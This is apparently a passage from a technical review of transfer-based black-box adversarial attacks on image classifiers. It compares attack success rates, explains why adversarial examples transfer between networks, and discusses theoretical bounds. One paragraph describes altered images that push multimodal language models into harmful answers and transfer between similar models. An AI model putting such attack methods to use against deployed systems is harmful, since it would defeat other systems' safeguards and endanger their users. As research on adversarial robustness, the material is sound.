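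In the 2021 paper, the stated budget for Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.15 to 0.1, which should have weakened every attack. Yet the pure attack's success rates match those of 2019 to within rounding for all six algorithms. The team may have reused the old pure results and rerun only the mixed attack at the smaller budget. If so, the 2021 comparison understates what the queries add. The 2019 comparison is more reliable because both attacks have the same stated budget.

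### Why the gain is larger on Fashion-MNIST

The pure untargeted attack with MIM failed on 35% of Fashion-MNIST images and 38% of CIFAR-10 images. The mixed attack reduced the number of failures by about 70% on Fashion-MNIST and by about a quarter on CIFAR-10. A ceiling on success cannot explain this difference, because both datasets had similar room for improvement.

More likely, the small substitute can copy the Fashion-MNIST victim more closely. Greyscale images of clothing are easier to classify than colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and VGG-16 is a plain stack of convolutional layers, much like a larger version of the substitute. ResNet-56 is far deeper and has shortcut connections between layers. Extra labels help little if the substitute is too small or too different from the victim to reproduce the victim's decision boundary.

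The results for the different algorithms fit this explanation. An iterative attack such as BIM follows the substitute's gradients closely, which helps only if those gradients resemble the victim's. In the mixed attack on Fashion-MNIST, BIM beat FGSM by 89% to 83% untargeted and by 50% to 33% targeted. On CIFAR-10, FGSM still beat BIM untargeted, by 67% to 62%, probably because BIM's extra steps were still exploiting features specific to the substitute.

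The spacing of the synthetic images may matter too. Each augmentation step moves a pixel by 0.1, which is twice the CIFAR-10 budget but less than the Fashion-MNIST budget of 0.15. After several rounds, the images can be even farther from the originals. The CIFAR-10 attacker therefore learns the victim's labels mostly at points beyond the reach of the final attack, and these may be a poor guide to the labels within reach. The larger Fashion-MNIST budget also lets an attacker with a good substitute change each pixel more. But the budget alone would not explain the gap, because the pure attacks had similar success rates on the two datasets.

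The victims were also trained differently. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, the CIFAR-10 network was trained on randomly altered copies of its images, a standard way to improve accuracy, while the Fashion-MNIST network was not. The attacker used no altered copies for either dataset, so it had exactly the images the Fashion-MNIST victim learned from, but only the originals for CIFAR-10. Separating these explanations would require varying the substitute, λ and the victim's training one at a time.

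### Can the pure attack be stronger?

In Mahmood and colleagues' results, the pure attack sometimes outperformed the mixed one, which contradicts their statement that it is always equal or weaker. On undefended models, untargeted C&W and EAD succeeded more often in the pure attack on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. C&W's success rate on Fashion-MNIST was 9% in the pure attack and 5% in the mixed attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 8% in the pure attack and 2% in the mixed attack.

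These exceptions hardly matter to an attacker, because C&W and EAD examples rarely transfer without an extra margin. An attacker with either kind of substitute would choose MIM. With MIM, the mixed attack was stronger on both undefended models.

More important exceptions occur with defended models. Against the eight-network version of the buffer-zone defence, the pure attack with untargeted MIM succeeded on 10% of images for both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the mixed attack succeeded on 8% and 7% respectively. Those gaps are small enough to be due to chance. *Besting the Black-Box* reports a much larger gap for a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The pure attack with MIM succeeded on 46.6% of images and the mixed attack on 23.3%.

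The mixed attack can do worse than the pure attack, because its extra images and labels can produce a substitute whose adversarial examples transfer less well. In principle, query access can't hurt an attacker, who can always ignore the victim's labels and run the pure attack, but the mixed attack is only one way to use the queries and may not be the best. A tester who wants to know how vulnerable a model is should run both attacks and report the higher success rate.

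### Varying the share of training data

The 2019 paper measures the attacker's strength by *D*, the number of training images available to the attacker. Papernot and colleagues used *D* = 150 in their main MNIST attack, and the mixed attack on CIFAR-10 uses *D* = 50,000. Mahmood and colleagues varied *D* from 1% to 100% of the original training set, keeping the substitute's architecture, the number of rounds and λ the same.

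The table gives attack success rates on the undefended CIFAR-10 model. The first and last rows come from the 2021 paper, whose full-data results agree with the gains reported in *Beware the Black-Box*. The 25% row gives lower bounds derived from the results for the eight-network buffer-zone defence. That defence resisted 37.4 percentage points more of the untargeted MIM examples than the undefended model did. No model can resist more than 100% of the examples, so at least 37.4% must have succeeded against the undefended model.

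| Training-data share | Images held | FGSM, untargeted | MIM, untargeted | MIM, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 150 | 24.7% | – | – |
| 1% | 500 | 24.9% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 12,500 | at least 41.9% | at least 37.4% | at least 8.4% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 66.6% | 74.1% | 22.3% |

Increasing the attacker's training set from 150 images to 500 barely changed FGSM's success rate, probably because both sets are too small to teach a network much about colour photographs. Larger shares of the data raised success rates considerably, especially for targeted attacks. When the attacker's share grew from 1% to 100%, MIM's untargeted success rate rose about 3.6-fold and its targeted rate about ninefold.

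Each additional image helps less, on average, after the first quarter of the data. For FGSM, increasing the share from 1% to 25% added 12,000 images and at least 17 points. The remaining 37,500 images added at most 24.7 points, less than half as much per image. The pattern is weaker for MIM, which gained at least 16.7 points from the first increase and at most 36.7 from the rest. These bounds do not establish a share beyond which more data is useless.

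The best choice of algorithm also depends on how much training data the attacker has. The one-step FGSM did slightly better than MIM with 1% of the training set, but MIM did better by 7.5 points with the full set. This is further evidence that careful optimisation on the substitute is worthwhile only when the substitute resembles the victim.

Training data raised the success rate much more than queries did in this experiment. With all the training images and no queries, the pure attack with MIM succeeded on 61.6% of images in untargeted attempts. The mixed attack, which used queries but only 500 training images, succeeded on 20.7%. Adding queries to the full dataset raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 53.4 points from giving the mixed attack the rest of the training images.

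However, the experiment varied more than the share of real images. With a fixed number of rounds, the number of synthetic images grows in proportion to the starting set. Under the doubling rule, the attacker with 500 images trained on 4,000 labelled images, while the attacker with the full dataset trained on 400,000. The second attacker also made a hundred times as many queries and, with the same number of passes through the data, a hundred times as many training updates. An attacker with 500 images who was able to make many queries could run more rounds or have the victim label unrelated photographs, as Jindal and colleagues did. A fairer test of the training data's value would give every attacker the same number of queries and amount of training.

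### The claimed improvement over the 2016 attack

The abstract of *Besting the Black-Box* describes the mixed attack as at least 30% more effective than the attack of Papernot and colleagues. For untargeted attacks on undefended models, the paper later reports increases of 49.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 31.1 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, which it attributes to the extra data. However, the mixed attack also uses a better algorithm, so these increases combine the effects of both changes.

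The CIFAR-10 figure is the difference between 24.7%, for the old attack with FGSM and 0.3% of the data, and 74.1%, for the mixed attack with MIM and all the data. The paper also reports the mixed attack with FGSM, so the effect of replacing FGSM with MIM can be separated from the rest of the difference. The Fashion-MNIST starting value below assumes that Mahmood and colleagues calculated the 31.1 points in the same way.

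| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Small seed set, FGSM | 24.7% | 57.8% (implied) |
| Full training set, FGSM | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| Full training set, MIM | 74.1% | 88.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger dataset accounts for 41.9 of the 49.4 points. On Fashion-MNIST, it accounts for 18.8 of the 31.1 points, and the change of algorithm accounts for the other 12.3. The claim of at least 30 points therefore holds on both datasets for the larger dataset and the change of algorithm combined, but only on CIFAR-10 for the larger dataset alone.

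Even this split is approximate, because the two changes interact. MIM did slightly worse than FGSM with 1% of the data, so switching to MIM before getting more data might not raise the CIFAR-10 rate. The effect attributed to data also includes the effects of the extra queries and training described above.

The baseline is weaker than the original attack as well. Papernot and colleagues ran six rounds of augmentation against MetaMind, but the comparison used four for every attacker. Starting from 150 images, four rounds of the doubling rule produce only 1,200 labelled images. The original attack was also developed for handwritten digits, which a network can learn from far fewer examples than it needs for colour photographs. The comparison shows that a small seed set makes a weak test on CIFAR-10, but not how well the 2016 method would perform with the mixed attack's query budget.

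### Is full access to the training data realistic?

Mahmood and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that few attackers would have all the training data, but they argue that the designer of a defence should prepare for the strongest possible attacker who sees only labels. The 2019 paper also draws an analogy with cryptography, where designers assume that everyone knows how a system works and keep only the key secret. It likewise treats the victim's weights as secret and the victim's training method as public, and notes that the training data is often public too.

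Assuming that the attacker has the original training data is reasonable for a model trained on a standard public dataset, but much less so for one trained on private medical scans or a company's transaction records. The attacker may have similar data in such cases, but the experiment that varied the attacker's share of the training data did not test similar data in place of the original. Mahmood and colleagues point out that new data takes effort to collect.

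The mixed attack also assumes unlimited queries. A commercial service may charge for each query, limit how many a customer can make, or investigate an account that submits hundreds of thousands of distorted images. An attacker who has the training data but faces such limits is in a position closer to that of the pure attack. In untargeted attempts with MIM, the pure attack succeeded on more than 60% of images against both undefended models.

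HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, is stronger than the mixed attack on undefended models. It is a boundary-search attack, a type the 2019 paper left out on the grounds that such attacks needed many queries and performed worse than pure attacks. When the team ran them for the 2021 paper, HopSkipJump succeeded on every image for both undefended models, and RayS succeeded on 98% of CIFAR-10 images and 91% of Fashion-MNIST images. Neither needs any of the victim's training data. The mixed attack is more useful to someone who wants to alter many images after a single round of queries, or who faces a defence that randomises its answers and so disrupts the search for a boundary.

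## Why do adversarial examples carry over from one model to another?

Adversarial examples can transfer because separately trained networks, such as the substitute and the victim, often respond similarly to small changes to an image. One account describes this similarity in terms of the models' gradients. Others attribute it to the training data or to how networks store what they learn.

### The first-order account

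Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the victim's loss as linear close to the image. Write *g*<sub>S</sub> and *g*<sub>V</sub> for the gradients of the substitute's loss and the victim's loss at *x*. A small change δ then gives

$$J_V(x+\delta, y) \approx J_V(x, y) + \delta \cdot g_V$$

The attacker cannot compute *g*<sub>V</sub>. With an L2 budget of ε, they instead take the step that raises the substitute's loss fastest, δ = ε*g*<sub>S</sub>/‖*g*<sub>S</sub>‖. Substituting this step gives the rise in the victim's loss:

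$$\Delta J_V \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{g_S \cdot g_V}{\|g_S\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|g_V\|_2 \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker steps along *g*<sub>V</sub> and gains ε‖*g*<sub>V</sub>‖, so cos θ is the fraction of that gain that carries over. The length of the substitute's gradient cancels out. For FGSM, which uses an L∞ budget, the gain is ε times the sum of the victim's gradient entries, each multiplied by the sign of the matching substitute entry. This gain is largest when the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel.

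In an invented example, a two-class victim gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, so its loss is 0.105. The label flips when the probability falls below 0.5, which means the loss has risen above 0.693. Let ε be 1 and the victim's gradient have length 2.

| Cosine | Rise in loss | Probability of correct class | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white-box) | 2.0 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.27 | Yes |
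| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | No |

The attack needs a cosine of at least 0.29. With a cosine of 0.1, it would need a budget of 2.9 instead of 1. A cosine of 0.1 is still far above chance, because a random direction in *d* dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√*d* with any fixed gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 0.018.

The linear approximation is already poor in this example because the logarithmic loss is nearly flat where the victim is confident and steepens as its confidence falls. If the gap between the two logits is linear instead, a step with a cosine of 0.1 shrinks it from 2.2 to 0.2, which leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.55 rather than 0.74. Demontis and colleagues avoid this problem by having the attack minimise the correct class's raw score. With any loss, however, the gradients change direction as the image moves, so the angle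 between them at the original image may be a poor guide to the angle later in the attack.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) measured this second problem on 500 ImageNet images and eight substitute–victim pairs. Random resizing sometimes improves transfer, and the study tested whether gradient alignment was associated with which images it changed from failure to success or back. Alignment at the original image was not associated with these changes in any pair, but alignment averaged over the ten steps of the attack had a modest association with them in all eight (0.22 on average).

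### Gradient size, alignment and complexity

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on MNIST images of eights and nines. They trained victims on 5,900 images and substitutes on 5,900 others, without querying the victims. They used six learning algorithms, including logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks, and trained a more complex and a less complex version of each. Complexity here means capacity to fit the training data, which they controlled mostly through regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

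As the formula predicts, pairs of models whose gradients had a higher cosine similarity yielded more similar perturbations, and transfer attacks between them came closer to causing as many errors as a white-box attack. An attacker can't use this measure directly because it requires the victim's gradient.

Among victims trained with the same learning algorithm, those with smaller gradients were also harder to fool. This pattern did not hold across algorithms, since the more complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. The formula gives only the rise in loss, and the rise needed to flip the label varies between kinds of model.

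Less complex models made better substitutes on average, even when they had only 20% of the substitute training data. Demontis and colleagues explain this by the variability of a substitute's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given point changes when the substitute is retrained on a different sample. A complex model's loss surface has many small peaks that depend on the sample, and an attack that climbs one of them may have no effect on the victim. The less complex substitutes had less variable losses and higher transfer rates.

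The team found much the same pattern on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that the classifier checks for malware. The main exception was random forests, which combine many decision trees. On MNIST, other models' examples fooled them easily, although a forest has no useful gradient, so the formula does not apply. One tree labelled an image as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On DREBIN, the attack could change only a few features, too few to affect most of the trees, so the forests resisted it much better.

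### How many directions do two models share?

The gradient is only one direction, and a model usually has others that also lead to errors. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular ones there are. Suppose an attack must raise the substitute's loss by *m* with a step of L2 length ε. Under the linear approximation, the step's cosine with the gradient must be at least *m*/(ε‖*g*<sub>S</sub>‖). The squared cosines of perpendicular directions with any one vector add up to at most 1, so the number of such directions *k* obeys

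$$k \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\, \|g_S\|_2}{m}\right)^2$$

Doubling the perturbation budget therefore allows four times as many directions. The team built the largest possible set of directions for each MNIST image at ε = 5 and tested each direction on a second network.

| Average per image | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the substitute | 44.28 | 15.18 |
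| Directions that also fool the victim | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the substitute | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the victim | 89% | 63% |

The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the two fully connected networks. The convolutional networks, which are closer to those in most later studies, shared about two. The attacks were also allowed a large L2 change of 5, equivalent to moving each of the 784 pixels by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. *PubDef* (2023) looked for the same structure in 264 adversarial versions of single CIFAR-10 images and found some evidence of a low-dimensional space, but only among examples from robustly trained models.

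Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Along an adversarial direction, the boundary of one undefended MNIST network was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first network's. An attack that moves the image about a fifth farther than the substitute's boundary would therefore often cross the victim's too. This fits the early finding by Szegedy and colleagues that the smallest possible adversarial changes transferred far better once enlarged.

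Some of this closeness comes from the data. The team moved images of threes towards the average seven, and sevens towards the average three, without using any model. At an L2 size of 4, this shift reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network kept 76% accuracy. Models that separate the classes accurately tend to be sensitive to the difference between the class averages, so one change can fool many of them.

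However, two accurate but fragile models may not share the same weaknesses. The team altered images of threes and sevens so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every three and matching signs in every seven. A quadratic model can use the product of the two pixels, which identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear model cannot. Both models were still easy to fool with their own adversarial examples, but these examples no longer transferred between them. Before the alteration, more than 60% had transferred.

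That dataset is artificial, but transfer can also fail almost completely on a practical task. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports that only 0.6% of examples transferred between one pair of networks, ProtoPNet-VGG16 and ResNet20.

### The shared-features account

The first-order account leaves open why the gradients of independently trained models should align. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the cause to patterns in the data that predict the class but that people do not notice. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they define a feature *f* as any function from an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

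$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can reverse which label it points to. In ordinary training, models learn any feature that improves accuracy, so models trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features. An attack that reverses one of these shared features in the substitute also reverses it in the victim.

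Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about the target class:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Alter each training image slightly until the classifier gives it a target class *t*. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5.
3. Relabel the altered image as *t*, so that to a person the label looks wrong.
4. Train a new classifier on the relabelled images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

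When they chose *t* at random, the new classifier was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. In a harder version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label *t*. The visible content of the training images was then consistently misleading, but the classifier still reached 43.7%. The corresponding figures on a reduced version of ImageNet were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The random-label result is weaker evidence than it looks. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that faint robust features in the altered images could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. Such leakage would not explain the 43.7% result, because the robust features in the dataset used for that result go with the wrong labels.

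To connect the test with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This is what the account predicts, although five architectures are a small sample, and some may simply resemble a ResNet-50 more closely in every respect.

### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

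Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that fool one network and almost no others. The method starts with a ResNet-18, *F*, and ten more ResNet-18s, *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>10</sub>, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. It then changes the image to minimise

$$J_F(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_{F_i}(x', y)$$

The first term pushes *F* towards the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct class. Nakkiran tested the result on a newly trained ResNet-18, then repeated the relabelling experiment with each label shifted to the next class.

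| | PGD, L∞ (8/255) | Nakkiran's method, L∞ (8/255) | PGD, L2 (2.5) | Nakkiran's method, L2 (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Transfer of the target class to a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy after training on relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |

The last row gives accuracy on the true labels. With Nakkiran's L∞ examples, the new classifier learned nothing useful from the changes that fooled the first network. It instead learned the visible content and matched the shifted labels on 75.9% of test images.

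This shows that some adversarial examples do not exploit features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues say in their reply that they never held that all of them do. The result supports their explanation of transfer, because removing the part of the change that other networks respond to also removed the part a new network could learn from. The first-order account is an equally good explanation of why these examples fail to transfer. Each step lowers the loss of ten ResNet-18s on the correct label, so it should seldom raise the loss of an eleventh.

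In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked how common the two kinds are in ordinary attacks. For each PGD example, they compared the average output of four other networks, identical except for their random starts, on the image before and after the change. They divided the difference by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the change barely affected the other networks' outputs, and they call such an example an *adversarial bug*. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond to the altered image much as they would to an image of a different class.

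On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful examples at small budgets, while feature-based examples dominated at larger ones. The score measures transfer, so it is not independent evidence that features cause transfer. A separate test comes closer to providing that evidence. The team applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts to adversarial images made at a budget of 16/255. Real features should survive these changes, which the attacked network had learned to ignore during training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target class 95.1% of the time, while examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time.

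Another recent explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the data force different networks to arrange their features in similar ways, so the same small change exploits the same overlaps. When the researchers removed superposition from a small model, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that changing superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and vice versa, but in a ResNet-18 the researchers could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. The evidence that superposition is linked to vulnerability is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes transfer.

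### Changes to pixels and changes to hidden layers

All the attacks so far change the input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compared them with attacks that add a change directly to a network's internal representation. Consider a network that computes *w*·φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is the representation in the last hidden layer. Now build a second network with representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the pixels affects them identically. A change *r* to the representation does not:

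$$\text{first network: } w\cdot r, \qquad \text{second network: } w\cdot(Qr)$$

If *Q* is a random rotation and *r* is the best L2 attack on the first network, the ratio of the two effects is the cosine of the angle between two random directions in *H* dimensions, where *H* is the number of units in the layer. The ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average absolute value is about √(2/(π*H*)), or 0.035 for a layer of 512 units.

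Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialization. Changes to the input succeeded about as often on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Changes to hidden layers transferred much less often, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the networks' representations may not yet have diverged much. The team allowed large changes, with L∞ budgets of 0.25 to 1, so the results show which kind of change can transfer but not how often a barely visible one would.

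The same distinction may explain why some attacks outside image classification fail to transfer. Some models that take both text and images use an adapter to convert images into vectors for a language model. Earlier studies had found that images altered to make one such model give harmful answers did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues regard altering these images as closer to changing the language model's representation than to changing its input. They got altered images to transfer, but only between models whose representations were geometrically similar.

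### Bounds on transfer

*TRS* (2021) turns the first-order account into proofs. It counts a targeted attack as transferring if both models label the original image correctly and both give the altered one the target class *t*. It assumes that both models are β-smooth: the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times the L2 distance moved. Let cos<sub>min</sub> and cos<sub>max</sub> be the smallest and largest cosines between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels. If the attack fails on the substitute with probability at most *q*, and the models' ordinary error rates are *e*<sub>S</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub>, the lower bound is

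$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \ge (1-q) - (e_S+e_V) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+q)+c_S(1-q)}{c_V+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-q)}{c_V+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2\cos_{\min}}$$

with

$$c_S = \max_x \frac{\min_k J_S(x',k) - J_S(x,t) + \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x J_S(x,t)\|_2}, \qquad c_V = \min_x \frac{\min_k J_V(x',k) - J_V(x,t) - \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x J_V(x,t)\|_2}$$

The bound rises as the gradients become more similar, but it is too loose to give useful numbers. If the substitute and the victim are the same model, every successful attack transfers, yet *c*<sub>V</sub> cannot exceed *c*<sub>S</sub>, so the right-hand side is at most zero.

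The upper bound adds the assumption that no loss gradient is longer than *B*:

$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \le \frac{\bar J_S + \bar J_V}{J_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\cos_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here *J̄*<sub>S</sub> and *J̄*<sub>V</sub> are the models' average losses on ordinary data, and *J*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest loss that either model assigns to class *t* on an unaltered input. The budget must be small enough to keep the denominator positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because no direction can be within a smaller angle of both.

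With invented values of 0.1 for the combined average loss, 5 for *J*<sub>min</sub> and 0.25 for βε², the effect of gradient alignment on the bound depends heavily on ε*B*. At ε*B* = 1, moving from identical to perpendicular gradients lowers the bound from 3.6% to 3.3%. At ε*B* = 2.3, it lowers the bound from 67% to 12%.

Both bounds depend on smoothness. Without it, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have nearly the same decision boundaries. The TRS paper compares two groups of CIFAR-10 networks, one trained only for perpendicular gradients and the other for smoothness as well. Under white-box PGD at ε = 0.01, the first group's combined accuracy was 0.0% and the second's was 50.5%. Smoothness also makes each network harder to attack directly, so reduced transfer within the group may explain only part of the difference.

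Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, studied attacks on several substitutes at once by borrowing from the theory of how models generalise. The substitutes play the part of training data, and the adversarial example plays the part of the model fitted to them. An example that fools only the substitutes has overfitted. They define *transferability error* as the shortfall in average loss, over all models the victim might be, between an adversarial example and the best possible one. With *N* substitutes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − *p*:

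$$\text{transferability error} \le 4R_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\,r\,b^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/r}\,H_a^{1/a}}{p}}$$

*R*<sub>N</sub> measures how well some input can make the substitutes' losses match random plus and minus signs, and it tends to be smaller for simpler models. The loss is at most *b*, *a* is any number above 1, and *r* = *a*/(*a* − 1). *H*<sub>a</sub> grows as the substitutes become more dependent on one another. The main theorem assumes that the victim comes from the same distribution of models as the substitutes. An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture cannot check this assumption.

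The bound favours many simple, independent substitutes. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues used up to 18 small networks to attack a ResNet-18, and success rose with the number of networks. The evidence for diversity is weaker. Under squared-error loss, an example's average loss across models is the loss of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions, so disagreement among models should help. But the variance was only about a tenth of the loss as the attacks progressed, and about a hundredth on CIFAR-10 when the team added more networks. Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from attacking seven ResNet-18s instead of one, perhaps because input changes already transferred almost as well as they could between such similar networks.

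### What the accounts predict

The first-order and shared-features accounts are compatible, since shared features are one reason gradients align. But the two accounts predict different observations.

| Observation | First-order account | Shared-features account |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size rarely causes errors | Predicted: its cosine with the gradient is near zero | Predicted: noise seldom imitates another class |
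| Examples transfer between models trained on separate data | Only if the gradients align, which it does not explain | Predicted |
| Transfer rises with the budget | Predicted, while the loss stays roughly linear | Not predicted without knowing how large a change each feature requires |
| Models agree on ordinary images but transfer is poor | Allowed: equal labels do not imply similar gradients | Allowed: the models may agree through robust features |
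| MIM transfers better than FGSM | Not predicted: one step along the sign of the gradient is already optimal | Not predicted |

MIM's advantage fits the overfitting analogy better, because BIM appears to overfit the substitute and momentum appears to reduce this. None of the accounts can be used to estimate the transfer rate for a new pair of models without access to the victim. They also mostly concern whether the victim makes an error, and a rise in the loss for the correct class does not determine which wrong label the victim assigns.

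## Why do untargeted attacks transfer more often than targeted ones?

Untargeted attacks transfer more often because any wrong label counts as success, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Liu, Chen and colleagues were the first to measure the difference on a dataset as large as ImageNet, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). Attacks crafted on a single network made other networks misclassify most images, but almost never as the target class.

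### The gap in 2016

Liu and colleagues used five pretrained ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 images that all five classified correctly and hand-picked a target class for each, far in meaning from the true one, such as sea lion for a pug. They crafted each adversarial image on one network and tested it on the other four, which gave 20 pairs of substitute and victim. The main attacks ran for 100 steps. The table gives the size of the change as the root-mean-square difference in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255.

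| Goal | Size of change | Success on the substitute | Mean success on victims | Range over the 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | about 1.3 | 100% | 8% | 0–16% |
| Untargeted | about 23 | 100% | 80% | 61–95% |
| Targeted | about 23 | 100% | 1.6% | 0–4% |
| Targeted | about 31 | 97–99% | 1.5% | 0–5% |

Larger perturbations raised the untargeted success rate tenfold but did not raise the targeted rate. These perturbations were also large by current standards, since an L∞ budget of 16/255 limits the root-mean-square change to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

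### The gap in recent benchmarks

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues test several attacks in both untargeted and targeted form. All of them use ResNet-50 as the substitute and an L∞ budget of 16/255, with 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Each table cell gives the untargeted rate followed by the targeted rate. ViT is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them with one another. The last column averages seven undefended victims and leaves out the substitute, which the benchmark's own averages include.

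| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 94.1% → 4.2% | 52.7% → 1.0% | 80.7% → 3.7% |
| STM | 90.2% → 14.9% | 56.7% → 3.4% | 79.3% → 15.1% |
| OPS | 98.8% → 19.7% | 90.6% → 13.0% | 96.5% → 23.7% |
| BSR | 96.8% → 27.2% | 54.3% → 4.4% | 84.5% → 27.0% |
| L2T | 95.1% → 80.5% | 63.2% → 41.5% | 85.5% → 77.6% |

BFA disrupts the substitute's internal features, and the other four attacks compute gradients on transformed versions of the image. The gap between untargeted and targeted success ranges from 8 to 77 percentage points. Some of BFA's gap arises before transfer, because its targeted version produced the target class on only 24.8% of images on the substitute. BSR reached the target on the substitute every time, so its gap arises entirely in transfer.

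The comparison is imperfect because the targeted attack ran for 30 times as many steps as the untargeted one. Against Visformer, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer, L2T had a higher targeted success rate (93.6%) than untargeted rate (88.0%), which would be impossible if both rates came from the same adversarial images. Some of the untargeted attacks might have done better with more steps.

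*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested how the number of steps affects untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Most attacks nearly reached their best success rates by 50 steps and gained little afterwards. MIM and several other momentum attacks did best at 10 steps and then got worse, apparently because they accumulated too much of the earlier gradients. A fair comparison would therefore tune the number of steps separately for each attack and each goal.

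The benchmark covers 30 transfer attacks, each run in both untargeted and targeted settings. SIA and the Bayesian attack clearly outperformed the rest in both, with SIA slightly better at causing any error and the Bayesian attack slightly better at producing the target class. Untargeted and targeted success are less closely linked in Wang and colleagues' results, where OPS had the highest untargeted rate of the five attacks above but a lower targeted rate than BSR or L2T.

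### Targeted successes are a subset of errors

When researchers score one set of altered images by both rules, the targeted rate is the victim's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that land on the target class:

$$P[V(x')=t] = P[V(x')\ne y]\;\cdot\;P[V(x')=t \mid V(x')\ne y]$$

In the 2020 ImageNet test by Inkawhich and colleagues, VGG-19 mislabelled almost half of the images, but only 2.9% of its wrong labels were the target label.

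However, an attacker who wants any error will usually run a different attack from one who wants a specific label, and aiming at a class can make examples less likely to cause any error. In Kurakin and colleagues' test with two copies of Inception v3, examples aimed at the least likely class transferred far less often than BIM examples, even when any wrong label counted as a success. Most of the targeted examples caused no error at all on the other copy.

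### A partial push reaches a nearer class

Write *z*<sub>k</sub> for the victim's logit for class *k* on the altered image. The two goals require

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{k\ne y} z_k > z_y, \qquad \text{targeted: } z_t > \max_{k\ne t} z_k$$

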